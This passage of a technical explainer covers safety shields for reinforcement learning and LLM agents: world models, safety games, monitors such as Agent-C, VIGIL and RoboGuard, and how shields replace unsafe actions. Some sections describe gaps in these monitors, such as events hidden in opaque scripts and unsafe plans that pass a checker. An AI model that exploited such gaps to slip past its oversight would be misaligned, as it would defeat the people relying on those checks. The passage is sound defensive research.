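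Such a failure can be hard to detect. Suppose the tank's gauge sticks at 50 litres. The model allows the level to stay the same for a second when the valve is open (1 litre in, 1 litre out) and also when it is closed (nothing in, nothing out). A constant reading of 50 is therefore always consistent with the model, and the shield never intervenes. If the agent leaves the valve open, the tank can overflow after 25 seconds.

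Small errors are easier to handle because the designer can build a margin into the model. If the gauge is always accurate to within 2 litres, a shield with that margin will forbid opening the valve at readings above 91 and closing it at readings below 6. This makes the shield stricter but keeps the guarantee. A margin can't account for a camera that sometimes misses a pedestrian. Könighofer and colleagues call it overly optimistic to leave sensor faults out of the model, and too pessimistic to assume that sensors always fail. They recommend giving faults a probability, which means accepting some risk.

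Experiments in simulators are a poor test of this weakness. In Seaquest, for example, Alshiekh and colleagues computed all the shield's inputs from the simulator's internal state, so the labels were always right.

### The dispute over world models

An engineer can get a tank's flow rates from a data sheet, but it is much less clear that anyone could list everything that might happen on a city street or in an unfamiliar kitchen. If nobody can, a shield for such a place would depend on a model that is probably wrong.

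Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their approach. They argue that it is unavoidable whenever the allowed actions depend on the state of the environment, because without a model there is no way to know which actions are allowed. They are right that this knowledge is necessary, since an agent can't learn from mistakes that it must never make. But that is no reason to think designers can get it for a kitchen.

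The same dispute has come up over a much more ambitious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which argues that developers of powerful AI systems should have to give a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee would rest on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which proves that the system satisfies the specification relative to the model or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow too many possible behaviors rather than too few. A shield's abstraction has to meet the same requirements, but these systems might interact with the whole economy.

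Dalrymple and colleagues also recognise the exception for rules about the agent's own actions. They write that without a world model, one can verify only relations between a system's inputs and outputs, not outcomes in the world. They rank world models from 0 to 5. Level 0 has no explicit model, level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, and level 4 is a model formally verified as a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Level 5 again has no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. The rule about the tank's valve would qualify for level 5, unlike "do not harm anyone".

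Nobody can predict human behaviour precisely, so one proposal is to specify a set of things a person might do and require a safety proof to cover all of them. A shield's abstraction treats the environment in the same way. In both cases, a larger set means the AI system is allowed to do less.

They then consider the objection that the world may be too complex for a sufficiently accurate model, and give three replies. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Calculating this bound requires knowing ε. With an ε of 0.1%, the bound after 1,000 steps is only 37%, and to keep it at 99% the model may be wrong at most about once in 100,000 steps.

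Another reply is that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, and if such a system can exist, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That doesn't seem to follow. A guarantee has to cover everything the system might do, but a planner needs accurate predictions only for the plan it picks, and it can pick one that avoids whatever it can't predict. The planner's knowledge may also be spread over the weights of a neural network, where nobody can check it.

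Their last reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. Alshiekh and colleagues give a similar reply. It works well against someone who prefers testing, since testing also relies on the assumption that the future will resemble the tests. But an explicit assumption can still be false, so the reply doesn't answer someone who doubts that the word "guaranteed" is justified.

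If people can't write the model by hand, a machine may have to learn it. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Yu (2026), warns that accurate predictions don't prove a learned model is safe to use, because errors in observations or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn predictive models that can also be formally analyzed, and build a symbolic abstraction alongside them.

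### Temporal rules for language-model agents

Agents built on large language models act by calling tools, such as a database query or a robot's navigation command. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, temporal logic has become the dominant specification language for verifying these agents. The systems below supervise language models that are already trained, so they don't have to handle exploration. Most of them also work with only a minimal environment model.

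*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which uses a record of past tool calls and their results. One of its rules for a shop's customer-service agent is that the agent may look up an order only after identifying the user by email, and only if that user owns the order. Agent-C can query the shop's stored data to check who owns the order. When the language model proposes a call, a solver checks whether adding it to the record would break a rule. If it would, the model has to generate a different call. On a standard benchmark, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, both leading models at the time. The agents also completed slightly more tasks.

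Agent-C doesn't predict what a tool will do. It doesn't need to for rules like this one, which only specify what must come before a call. The agent can always comply by not making the call, so it never reaches a state where a violation is unavoidable, as the car does when it is too close to the cliff. Rules about what must come after a call are harder. Agent-C can also express "after opening a file, close it", but if a required call is still missing when the session ends, it can only exit with an error status.

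Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, include a little more about the environment. Each contract pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee by the agent, both written in a version of LTL for finite traces. For example, a contract may assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data and guarantee that the agent keeps refunds within the authorised limit. Their system, ContrAgent, compiles the contracts into automata and blocks a call only when every possible continuation would violate an assumption or a guarantee.

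This test for bad prefixes is weaker than a shield's check. Suppose every refund must be followed immediately by a successful log entry. ContrAgent would allow the refund because the log entry might succeed. A shield whose model includes failures of the logging service would block it. However, ContrAgent is more cautious when an assumption is false. It blocks the call that makes the failure permanent, whereas the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues allows everything once the environment does something the model rules out.

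A record of tool calls can also be incomplete, and a missing event affects a monitor that relies on the record much as a wrong label would. VIGIL (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks temporal rules for agents that use third-party software packages. In 152 labelled runs, it caught 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Li and colleagues assume that the recorder is complete, and they state that VIGIL can't detect anything that never surfaces as a tool call, such as a computation inside an opaque script.

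Robots also need a model of their surroundings. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) uses a map that the robot builds as it moves, a graph of regions and objects. A language model takes the map and general rules such as "do not harm people" as input, and writes LTL formulas about specific places. Malicious users cannot reach this language model. The paper's system, RoboGuard, then checks each plan against an automaton for these formulas. In simulation, it reduced the success rate of the strongest attack prepared without access to RoboGuard from 92.3% to 2.3%.

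In one demonstration, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard generated a rule to protect them only after the robot had detected a person. Ravichandran and colleagues list an accurate world model among their requirements. They also warn that LTL may be unsuitable where the robot's dynamics are critical to safety, which would include the car and the cliff.

Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *GARV*, found a gap in this kind of check even when the map and the rule are both right. The rule was G ¬goto(construction area), and the robot's plan was goto(laboratory). The only route to the laboratory led through the construction area, but the plan passed because it named only the destination. They used RoboGuard's checker to test 14 plans from a language-model planner. Five caused format errors, and the checker accepted two unsafe plans among the other nine.

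Das and colleagues' remedy is an "action contract", which lists all the routes the robot might take for each action, so that a program can check every one against the rule. They prove that an approved plan is safe if the contract includes everything the robot's software can do. If the contract omits a route, the program can approve an unsafe plan, and if it includes routes the robot would never take, a safe plan can be rejected. In one test case, every shortest route was safe, but allowing routes one step longer added an unsafe one, and the plan no longer passed. They ran their tests on fixed maps without a physical robot, and they note that an outdated map would be enough to invalidate an approval.

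## Computing the shield by solving a game

The safety automaton records whether the rule still holds, and the environment abstraction records what can happen next. A program combines the two into a safety game to find out which actions are safe. The agent picks actions, and the environment picks what the agent observes and tries to make the agent break the rule. Real water and wind aren't adversaries, but an action that is safe against a hostile environment is safe against anything the abstraction allows.

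### The product of rule and model

In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, a state of the game is a pair (q, m), where q is a state of the safety automaton and m is a state of the model. In every round the environment picks a label l, the agent answers with an action a, and both automata read the pair (l, a):

next state = (δ(q, (l, a)), δ_M(m, (l, a)))

Here δ is the transition function of the safety automaton and δ_M that of the model. The play starts with both automata in their initial states and never ends. The agent wins if every state of the play is safe, and the set of safe states is

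F_G = all pairs (q, m) in which q is not the rule's error state, or m is the model's error state

So a state counts as safe once the environment has left its model, even if the rule is broken there. Without this clause, the environment could pick the label 0 one step after the tank held 50 litres, and no action would help. It could do the same from any other state, so the agent would lose everywhere and no shield would exist. The model limits the environment only because the environment loses the game by leaving it. A jump from 50 to 0 puts both automata into their error states at once, which counts as a win for the agent.

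Alshiekh and colleagues merge all the states outside the model into a single "paradise state", from which the agent can no longer lose. But if the agent breaks the rule while the environment is still within its model, the play contains an unsafe state, and the environment leaving the model later doesn't change that.

They also require that the model have no dead ends, which are states that the model accepts but from which every continuation eventually reaches its error state. No real run can pass through a dead end. In the game, however, the environment could enter one and cause a safety violation before the model reached its error state. The shield would then block actions to prevent a violation that could never happen in a real run.

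### Working backwards from the error states

The algorithm looks for the states from which the environment can force a violation. It begins with L₀, the set of error states (all states outside F_G), and enlarges it in rounds:

Lᵢ₊₁ = Lᵢ together with every state that has a label l for which all actions lead into Lᵢ

The computation stops when a round adds no new states to the set, which must happen because there are finitely many states. The states outside the final set form the winning region W.

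From a state that joined the losing set in round i, the environment can force an error within i steps by picking, at each state, the label that caused that state to join. From a state in W, whatever label the environment picks, at least one action leads to a state in W, since otherwise the algorithm would have added the original state to the losing set. An agent that always takes such an action stays in W and never reaches an error state.

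The shield allows an action if and only if the action leads to a state in W, whether the shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions or replaces disallowed ones. A shield can exist only if the game's initial state is in W. If the agent has too little control over what happens, the losing set grows until it includes the initial state.

### The tank's limits

For the tank, a state of the game consists of the valve automaton's state and the last label. Suppose the valve is free to change and the agent closes it at label 3. The new state is "Closed, two to go" with last label 3. The environment can then pick 2 and then 1, and the agent has to keep the valve closed both times. At the next step the agent could open the valve, but the environment moves first and can pick 0, which breaks the rule.

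The algorithm finds the same sequence in reverse, starting from the error state. The game enters this state when the label is 0 or 100 or when the agent moves the valve too early.

| Round | New losing states with the valve closed | New losing states with the valve open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | two to go, one to go or free, last label 1 | two to go, one to go or free, last label 98 or 99 |
| 2 | two to go or one to go, last label 2 | two to go or one to go, last label 96 or 97 |
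| 3 | two to go, last label 3 | two to go, last label 94 or 95 |
| 4 | none | none |

In round 1, every state with a closed valve and a last label of 1 is losing, because the environment can pick 0 next. "Closed, one to go" with label 2 becomes losing in round 2, because the environment can pick 1, and the agent's only legal action then leads to the losing state "Closed, free" with label 1. But "Closed, free" with label 2 never enters the losing set, since the agent can respond to the label 1 by opening the valve. The states with an open valve work the same way, except that the level can move by two litres per step, so each round adds two labels.

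Closing the valve at label k leads to "Closed, two to go" with last label k. This state is losing when k is 1, 2 or 3, so the shield allows closing only at 4 or above. Opening the valve at label k leads to "Open, two to go", which is losing when k is 94 or above, so the shield allows opening only at 93 or below. The table also shows that the agent must open a closed valve at label 1 and close an open one at 98 or 99.

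The game for the tank has 602 states, including one merged error state and the paradise state. The others combine six valve states with about a hundred labels. Most states are winning, and in the calculation above only 18 are losing besides the error state. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that closing the valve in a losing situation might be fine, because the level could stay the same for a step. The shield blocks the action anyway, because the bad case is still possible in the model.

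### How long it takes

A simple implementation re-examines every state in every round. A faster one counts, for each pair of a state and a label, the actions that don't yet lead into the losing set. When a state joins the set, the program looks up each transition into that state and subtracts one from the counter for the state and label where the transition starts. When a counter reaches zero, the environment can force a loss by choosing that label, so the counter's state joins the losing set too.

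This method handles each transition at most once, so its running time is linear in the size of the game graph. Game theorists call the losing set the environment's attractor, and *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives the time to compute it as O(m) for a graph with m edges. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) refines the bound by setting up each counter only when it is first needed, so that the work depends only on the transitions that end in the losing set.

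Alshiekh and colleagues computed all their shields in seconds on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory. The shield for the tank took less than a second. The shield for a 9 × 9 grid world, which prevented the agent from hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row, took 2 seconds. The shield for a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent took 0.6 seconds, and the one for the driving simulation took 2 seconds.

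### What makes a game large

Even a linear-time algorithm is little help if the graph is enormous. The game has a state for every pairing of a state in the rule's safety automaton with a state in the model. For an invariant, such as "never collide", the automaton has only one state besides the error state, so the game is about as large as the model. The model grows quickly as features are added, because it needs a state for every combination of their values. On a grid of 100 cells, one drone has 100 possible positions, two drones have 10,000 combinations of positions, and five have 10 billion. Könighofer and colleagues write that the best current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

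Hidden information makes this worse, because a shield that can't observe the full state has to track the set of states the environment might be in, and 30 possible states already have about a billion subsets. According to *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), computing a shield in this setting is EXPTIME-complete, meaning no algorithm can avoid exponential time in the worst case. The paper proposes computing several local shields, each over a smaller state space, and combining them into one that keeps the guarantee. This requires a problem with parts that the designer can treat separately.

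A large shield can also be slow to use, since the program has to look up each state in a huge table. The three methods below reduce the work.

### Analysing only what is about to happen

An agent visits only a tiny fraction of the states in a large game, so analysing the rest in advance may be wasted effort. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes how to compute the shield while the agent runs. The agent moves through corridors that it shares with other agents and makes a decision only at the end of each corridor, which leaves the travel time to compute the shield for that decision.

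As soon as the agent enters a corridor, the program builds a small MDP. It covers everything the other agents might do until the agent reaches the end of it, and everything that might happen in the h steps after that. A model checker then computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision for each corridor the agent could take next, and the shield blocks those that are too risky compared with the safest one. The other agents follow known probabilities here, whereas the environment in the tank's game is hostile. If one of them makes a choice before the agent arrives, the program can update its results to reflect that choice.

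They tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which every bend in a snake's tail counts as part of the state. The number of states grows exponentially with the snake's length, but going from length 10 to 15 had little effect on the computation time. The horizon h had a large effect:

| Horizon | Time to compute one decision's shield |
|---|---|
| up to 17 steps | less than 1 second in the worst case |
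| 20 steps | less than 1 second on average, about 3 seconds in the worst case |
| close to 30 steps | more than 10 seconds on average, minutes in the worst case |

For comparison, they cite an earlier shield for a similar game that took about six hours to compute in advance for a horizon of 10. But that calculation happens only once, while an online shield needs a new one for every decision. At one second each, six hours covers 21,600 decisions, and a learner may need more than that. A robot can run the online calculations while it is travelling, but in a fast simulator they would slow down training.

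The horizon also limits the guarantee. In the tank, closing the valve at label 3 causes a violation three steps later, so a shield with a two-step horizon would allow it. The backward algorithm doesn't have this limit because it continues until it has found every losing state.

### Rules that change during a run

A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it goes, and each new obstacle changes the rule. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) study a car-like robot that sees only a small square around itself. They divide the square into at least 20 × 20 cells, any of which may contain an obstacle. Preparing a shield for every arrangement of obstacles on a 20 × 20 grid would mean solving 2⁴⁰⁰ games. Solving a game from scratch whenever the view changes is possible but slow.

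Before the run, their program computes a shield for each cell by solving a game in which that cell contains the only obstacle. During the run, it forms the dynamic shield by keeping only the actions allowed by the shields of all obstacles in view.

This intersection isn't yet safe. Suppose the robot is driving into a narrowing gap between two obstacles. The shield for the left obstacle lets it continue because it can still swerve right, and the shield for the right obstacle lets it continue because it can still swerve left. The robot would then reach a point where the two shields allow no common action. The program therefore runs the backward algorithm again, on the intersection, to remove such dead ends. Starting from the intersection is faster than starting from scratch, because the individual shields have already eliminated many transitions. It also blocks nothing unnecessarily, because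 Corsi, Mallik and colleagues prove that any shield for the combined rule that never gets stuck allows only actions from the intersection.

Preparing the individual shields took about 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 minutes on the finest, including the time to build the model. During the run, an update took on average between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, which was up to five times faster than solving a new game. That may be too slow for the modelled robot, which takes a step every 0.1 seconds.

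The robot also needs protection from obstacles it can't see yet. The shield treats everything outside the visible square as an obstacle, so the robot always has a way to stay inside. If the robot moves to a position outside the new shield's winning region, the old shield stays in use until the program finds a new one that works. This method is provably safe as long as the obstacles don't move. It is also very cautious, and the robot got stuck in some simulations.

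### Leaving the shield off where the policy is proved safe

When Corsi and colleagues tested arithmetic shields in 2024, computing the shield took less than 3 seconds, but calling it at every step was slow. They therefore switch it on only where they could not prove the trained neural network safe.

A sampling program first divides the space of possible inputs into regions and looks for unsafe decisions in each one. The verifier Marabou then tries to prove that the network is safe throughout each region where sampling found none. Any region where it finds a counterexample also counts as unsafe. This left an average of about 60,000 unsafe regions, and checking them all at every step would have used up much of the time saved. The program therefore merges nearby regions. The merged regions can include some safe inputs, so the shield sometimes runs unnecessarily, but it always runs when the network's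 decision would be unsafe.

With this method, the shield was active for 29% to 45% of steps in the two-dimensional navigation task, and the slowdown relative to an agent without a shield fell from 31–40 times to 13–22 times. In a second task, in which a robot navigates without a map, the slowdown fell from 4.4–4.8 times to 1.5–3.6 times. But Corsi and colleagues skipped the verifier in that task to save time and relied on sampling alone, so the guarantee there is only probabilistic. The absolute slowdowns also depend on the size of the shield, for which they encoded 1,000 formulas per task.

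Verifying each network in the first task took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours. Each proof applies only to the network that was verified, and every learning update changes the weights, so in this form the method suits an agent that has finished training. Corsi and colleagues leave its use during training to future work.

Testing could not have replaced the verifier. The five best of more than 250 agents trained for the first task had no collisions in 100 random trials, but the verifier found inputs that would make each of them collide.

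### Tools

Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues (2021), in *TEMPEST*, describe what they call the first available tool for computing shields. Tempest is a C++ program built on Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems. The user describes the environment as a game in an existing modelling language, PRISM-games, in which each state belongs to one player and moves can have random outcomes. The user then states what the shield should guarantee, for example:

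`<PreSafety, γ = 0.9> <<shield>> Pmax=? [G<=14 !crash]`

This specifies a shield placed before the agent. For each action, Tempest computes the highest probability of avoiding a crash for the next 14 steps if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield blocks the action if this probability is below 0.9. Writing "PostSafety" instead produces a shield placed after the agent. The output is a table that lists either the allowed actions in each state or the replacement for each blocked action.

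Tempest uses value iteration, which starts with a rough estimate for every state and repeatedly updates it from the estimates for the next states. Pranger and colleagues used Tempest to keep a warehouse robot from colliding with other robots, in games with between 5,184 and 186,624 states. Tempest can also compute shields that optimise a long-run average. One such shield overrides a traffic-light controller when the penalty for waiting cars outweighs the penalty for interfering.

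Reinforcement learning researchers mostly work in Python, and before TempestPy they had to load Tempest's table into their programs by hand. TempestPy, a library by Pranger and Könighofer, removes this step. It computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and stores the results. The user sets the highest acceptable risk separately, so trying a stricter limit doesn't require solving the model again.

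The same release gave Tempest its first sound algorithm for games with several players, and TempestPy uses it by default. Tempest's earlier results for these games came without a guarantee, because value iteration approaches the right answer gradually and may underestimate a risk if it stops too early.

Both tools store each state of the model separately, which Pranger and Könighofer say limits them to small state spaces. They plan to add symbolic methods, which represent whole sets of states by formulas. The dynamic shields for the car-like robot already use such methods. For systems that mix continuous motion with discrete events, *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool that computes shields and stores them as compact decision trees. The tool connects directly to Uppaal Stratego, which can use the shields during reinforcement learning.

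## A shield before the learner and a shield after it

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of the actions that lead to a state in the winning region W before the agent chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action if it leads out of W. Alshiekh and colleagues call the two placements "preemptive" and "post-posed". The placement affects which learning algorithms can use the shield and what an agent learns from a blocked action.

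### Two constructions from one winning region

Let g be the current state of the safety game, l the label that the shield has just observed, and δ(g, l, a) the state that follows if the environment receives action a. The pre-shield outputs a set:

allowed(g, l) = all actions a for which δ(g, l, a) is in W

The post-shield also reads the agent's proposed action a, and it outputs a single action:

- a, if δ(g, l, a) is in W
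- a′, if it is not

Here a′ is some action for which δ(g, l, a′) is in W. The designer may pick any such action, but the choice has to stay fixed for the convergence argument in a later section to hold.

Both shields then update their state using the action that the environment received, which for a post-shield may be the shield's replacement for the agent's proposal. If the shield used the proposal instead, its record of the valve would stop matching the real valve.

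*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) points out that both kinds of shield are synthesized the same way, from the strategy that allows every action that stays in W. A designer can therefore solve the game once and decide later whether to place the shield before or after the learner.

### One second at level 95

Suppose the tank's valve has been closed long enough that it may now be opened, the label is 95, and the agent tries to open it. Opening the valve leads to "Open, two to go" with last label 95, a losing state. Keeping it closed leads to "Closed, free" with last label 95, which is in W.

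| Stage | Pre-shield | Post-shield |
|---|---|---|
| The label 95 arrives | The shield checks both actions and outputs the list {close} | The shield waits |
| The agent chooses | "Close", the only action on the list | "Open" |
| Before the action reaches the valve | Nothing changes | The shield checks "open" and replaces it with "close" |
| The valve receives | "Close" | "Close" |
| The shield's new state | "Closed, free", last label 95 | "Closed, free", last label 95 |

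The tank behaves identically in both cases because there are only two actions, and blocking one leaves only the other. If there were several safe actions, an agent with a pre-shield would choose among them itself, whereas a post-shield would choose for it.

### Letting the agent rank its proposals

A post-shield may replace an unsafe action with one that the agent rates poorly. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent submit a ranked list of one or more actions. The shield executes the first safe action on the list and chooses one itself only if every listed action is unsafe. If the list contains every action, the shield always executes the agent's highest-ranked safe action, which the agent would also have picked from a pre-shield's list.

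Ranking also lets the agent learn more from each step. Suppose a robot on a grid has a wall to its north and an opponent about to enter the cell to its east. The robot submits the list north, east, south, and the shield rejects north and east and executes south. The robot can then update three entries in its Q-table. It updates south with the reward it received, and north and east with whatever it records for rejected proposals. If south had been unsafe too, the shield would have executed west, and the robot could have made four updates. In general, a list of k unsafe actions allows k + 1 updates.

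### What to record when the shield replaces an action

In Alshiekh and colleagues' method, when a post-shield replaces an action, the agent updates its policy for the executed action using the observed reward. It can also update its policy for the proposed action, using either a penalty or the same reward.

To see the difference, suppose the tank's reward is minus the energy the heater uses, and every table entry starts at 0. The level has fallen to 94, where the shield still forbids opening the valve. The agent has chosen "close" here before, and that entry is −4. The entry for "open" is still 0, so the agent proposes "open". The shield executes "close", the reward is −1, and the level falls to 93, where the best available value is −5.

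With a discount factor of 0.9, the update target for "close" is −1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −5.5. If the learning rate is 0.5, the entry moves halfway to the target, from −4 to −4.75. The penalty of −10 replaces the reward, so its target is −10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −14.5. The table below shows how both entries change under the two options, and also if the agent records nothing for "open". The last two columns give the values that the entries approach if the same step happens many times.

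| Recorded for "open" | "Open" after one step | "Close" after one step | "Open" in the long run | "Close" in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | −7.25 | −4.75 | −14.5 | −5.5 |
| Same reward as "close" | −2.75 | −4.75 | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | −4.75 | 0 | −5.5 |

With the penalty, the agent prefers "close" after one step. With the same reward, it proposes "open" a little longer, and then the two entries become equal. The equal entries are accurate because proposing "open" at this level has the same effect as proposing "close".

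If the agent records nothing for "open", it keeps proposing "open" forever, and the error spreads to other states. Q-learning values a state by its best entry, so level 94 appears to be worth 0 when its true value is −5.5. Keeping the valve closed at 95 then appears to be worth −1, although its true value is −5.95. The agent may steer the tank towards levels where the shield blocks an action, because the blocked action still has its optimistic starting value.

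Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, proved that when an agent's actions are modified, by a shield or otherwise, Q-learning from the executed actions converges to the values those actions would have without the modification. But the proof assumes, as is usual, that the agent keeps trying every action. A shield prevents blocked actions from ever being executed, so the agent has no data from which to learn their values.

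In their 2025 review, Könighofer and colleagues warn that a post-shield can disrupt the association between an action and its reward, and they recommend tying the reward to the action the shield chose instead of the agent's original choice. This prevents the mistake of crediting "open" with the reward and leaving "close" without an update. Taken literally, it also rules out giving "open" the same reward as "close", and it produces the last row of the table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says more loosely that the part of the learner that estimates values should learn from the executed action, "not only the proposed unsafe action".

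A Q-learner can follow the stricter advice safely if it also receives the list of actions the shield allows. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of Q-learning that considers only allowed actions when computing the best value in the next state. In the example, it would ignore the 0 for "open" and assign level 94 a value of −5.5.

### Why the shield stays on after training

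If someone removed the shield from the tank after training, an agent that had recorded the same reward for both actions could open the valve at 94, depending on how it breaks ties. Three seconds of maximum inflow would then bring the level to 100 and break the rule. An agent that had recorded nothing for "open" would open the valve, because 0 is its highest entry. An agent trained with a pre-shield has the same gap in its table, because it could never choose "open" at this level.

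Penalties make the agent safer without its shield, but they don't guarantee that the final policy contains no unsafe actions, as Alshiekh and colleagues note. The agent learns about a penalty only in states where it has proposed the unsafe action. If the level never reached 97 with the valve closed during training, both entries for that state are still 0. A neural network might or might not generalise from 94 to 97. Switching off the shield would require a separate proof that the trained policy is safe, like those Corsi and colleagues obtained for parts of their networks' input space.

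### Penalties with neural networks

Equal entries in a table do no harm as long as the shield is on, but with continuous actions, equal values can stop learning. Suppose a robot's safe speed is at most 1 metre per second, and the shield replaces any higher speed with exactly 1. Every proposal above 1 then gives the same result, so the estimated value has no slope there. A network that improves its policy by following that slope can't learn from it to propose lower speeds.

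Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this "action aliasing". They compare a learner that treats the shield as part of the environment and learns the value of proposals with one that treats the shield as part of its policy and learns the value of executed actions. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the highest achievable return is the same for both. Aliasing affects both, but in their experiments it did more damage when the shield was part of the policy. In that setup, the learner has to calculate how changing the proposal would change the executed action, and often the executed action would stay the same.

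When the shield is part of the environment, a common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, such as w times the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action. With w = 1, the robot's penalty is 0.25 for proposing 1.5 and 4 for proposing 3, so the learner again has a gradient towards the safe speeds. The penalty also changes the agent's objective, which is now the reward minus the penalties.

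Krasowski and colleagues compared ways of recording a replaced action on a simulated quadrotor that had to hold its position. They tested five learning algorithms, with ten runs of each. Recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Recording the executed action worked worse than recording the proposed one when the replacement was a random safe action, but better when the replacement was the nearest safe action.

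They suggest that a random replacement often differs greatly from anything the policy would have chosen. This is a problem for on-policy algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which assume that their training data come from the current policy. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can learn from actions another policy chose. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend recording executed actions only with off-policy algorithms, and using penalties wherever feasible. This limits the review's advice to off-policy algorithms.

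Their evidence comes from two simple balancing tasks, and they warn that penalties may need careful tuning on other tasks. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the result was the opposite, and only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path.

### Which learning algorithms fit each placement

A pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that accepts a mask marking each action as allowed or forbidden. A masked Q-learner explores by choosing at random among the allowed actions, and otherwise takes the one with the highest value. An algorithm that learns probabilities for its actions sets those of forbidden actions to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. If the agent would fly north with probability 0.5, east with 0.3 and south with 0.2, and the shield forbids north, the new probabilities are 0.6 for east and 0.4 for south.

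Könighofer and colleagues note that PPO and deep Q-learning both have masked versions, which makes a pre-shield easy to add. If an algorithm has no masked version, adding a pre-shield can mean rewriting it. Their drone experiments used masked PPO, so they did not have to decide how to credit replaced actions.

Masks are also harder to use with continuous actions, because the shield can't list infinitely many of them. Krasowski and colleagues proposed stretching or shrinking the agent's range of actions to fit the safe range. If the agent can choose any acceleration from −1 to 1 and only −0.5 to 0.5 is safe, the program halves the agent's choice. Their formula requires both ranges to have the same centre. It has no solution if the robot must accelerate by at least 0.2 to escape an obstacle, because the safe range then excludes 0.

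A post-shield works with any learning algorithm because it only changes actions before they reach the environment. The agent doesn't need to accept a mask or have access to the shield. A designer can therefore add a post-shield to an agent that has finished training, as *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does with a trained Q-learner. The question of credit doesn't arise in that case, since the agent no longer learns.

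A policy that has finished training can't adapt to its shield. Suppose a trained drone always flies north from a certain cell, but a new crane blocks the way and the shield makes the drone hover instead. At each step the drone will choose north again, and the shield will override it again. The drone won't crash, but it will hover there until its battery runs low. An agent that was still learning could find another route.

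Könighofer and colleagues warn that a post-shield can slow exploration during training because it overwrites the agent's actions. Pranger and Könighofer mention that it may also bias what the agent learns from corrected actions. So a pre-shield seems the better default for an agent with few actions and a learning algorithm that supports action masking.

A post-shield can take less computing time than a pre-shield. A pre-shield has to check every action at every step, while a post-shield checks only the action the agent proposes and, if that is unsafe, finds one safe replacement. This makes little difference when the shield is a lookup table, but it matters more when each check requires a new calculation, such as finding all the positions a robot could reach.

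### Choosing the replacement

When a post-shield has several safe actions to choose from, any of them preserves the safety guarantee, but some may hurt the agent's performance. For example, if a drone proposes flying north into a building, the shield could safely replace that action with hovering, flying east or flying south.

The simplest replacement for an unsafe action is a fixed one, such as hovering. The designer needs to find only one safe action for each situation, and a robot that computes its shield as it moves may not have time to find more. But during training, the agent sees the results of hovering far more often than those of other actions. Choosing randomly among the safe actions spreads its experience more evenly, but also makes the agent act at random whenever it proposes something unsafe. Krasowski and colleagues cite a study of energy management in which a fixed safe controller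 outperformed random replacement. In their own tests, a fixed controller combined with a penalty was among the best methods.

The shield can also pick a safe action close to the one the agent chose. For continuous actions, it can take the nearest safe action. This puts the agent right at the edge of what is safe, and Krasowski and colleagues found that several corrections in a row could leave it with very little room to maneuver. Discrete actions, such as moving north, south or east, may have no meaningful distance between them unless the designer defines one.

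TempestPy lets the user write the replacement rule as a function. Pranger and Könighofer suggest a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action with the highest Q-value. In the example, the lowest risk might mean flying south, away from the building, while the highest Q-value might mean flying east around it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the highest Q-value, which is easy to read from a Q-learner's table. Choosing the highest Q-value disturbs the agent's plan the least, but the shield then needs access to the agent's values, so it no longer works with every agent.

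### When no action is safe

A shield with an absolute guarantee always has a safe action to allow, as long as the agent starts in W and the model is correct. The list of safe actions can be empty if the agent starts outside W, or if the shield works with probabilities and every action exceeds the accepted risk. Könighofer and colleagues write that when no safe action exists, the practical solution is to lower the safety requirements if possible.

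When every action exceeds the risk limit, TempestPy's pre-shield allows only the least risky one. For example, if the limit is 5% and the risk of a crash is 12% for flying north, 8% for flying east and 30% for hovering, the shield allows only east. A post-shield that replaces unsafe actions with the least risky one also chooses east. A post-shield that always replaces them with hovering would choose the riskiest of the three, so a fixed replacement needs a separate rule for these states.

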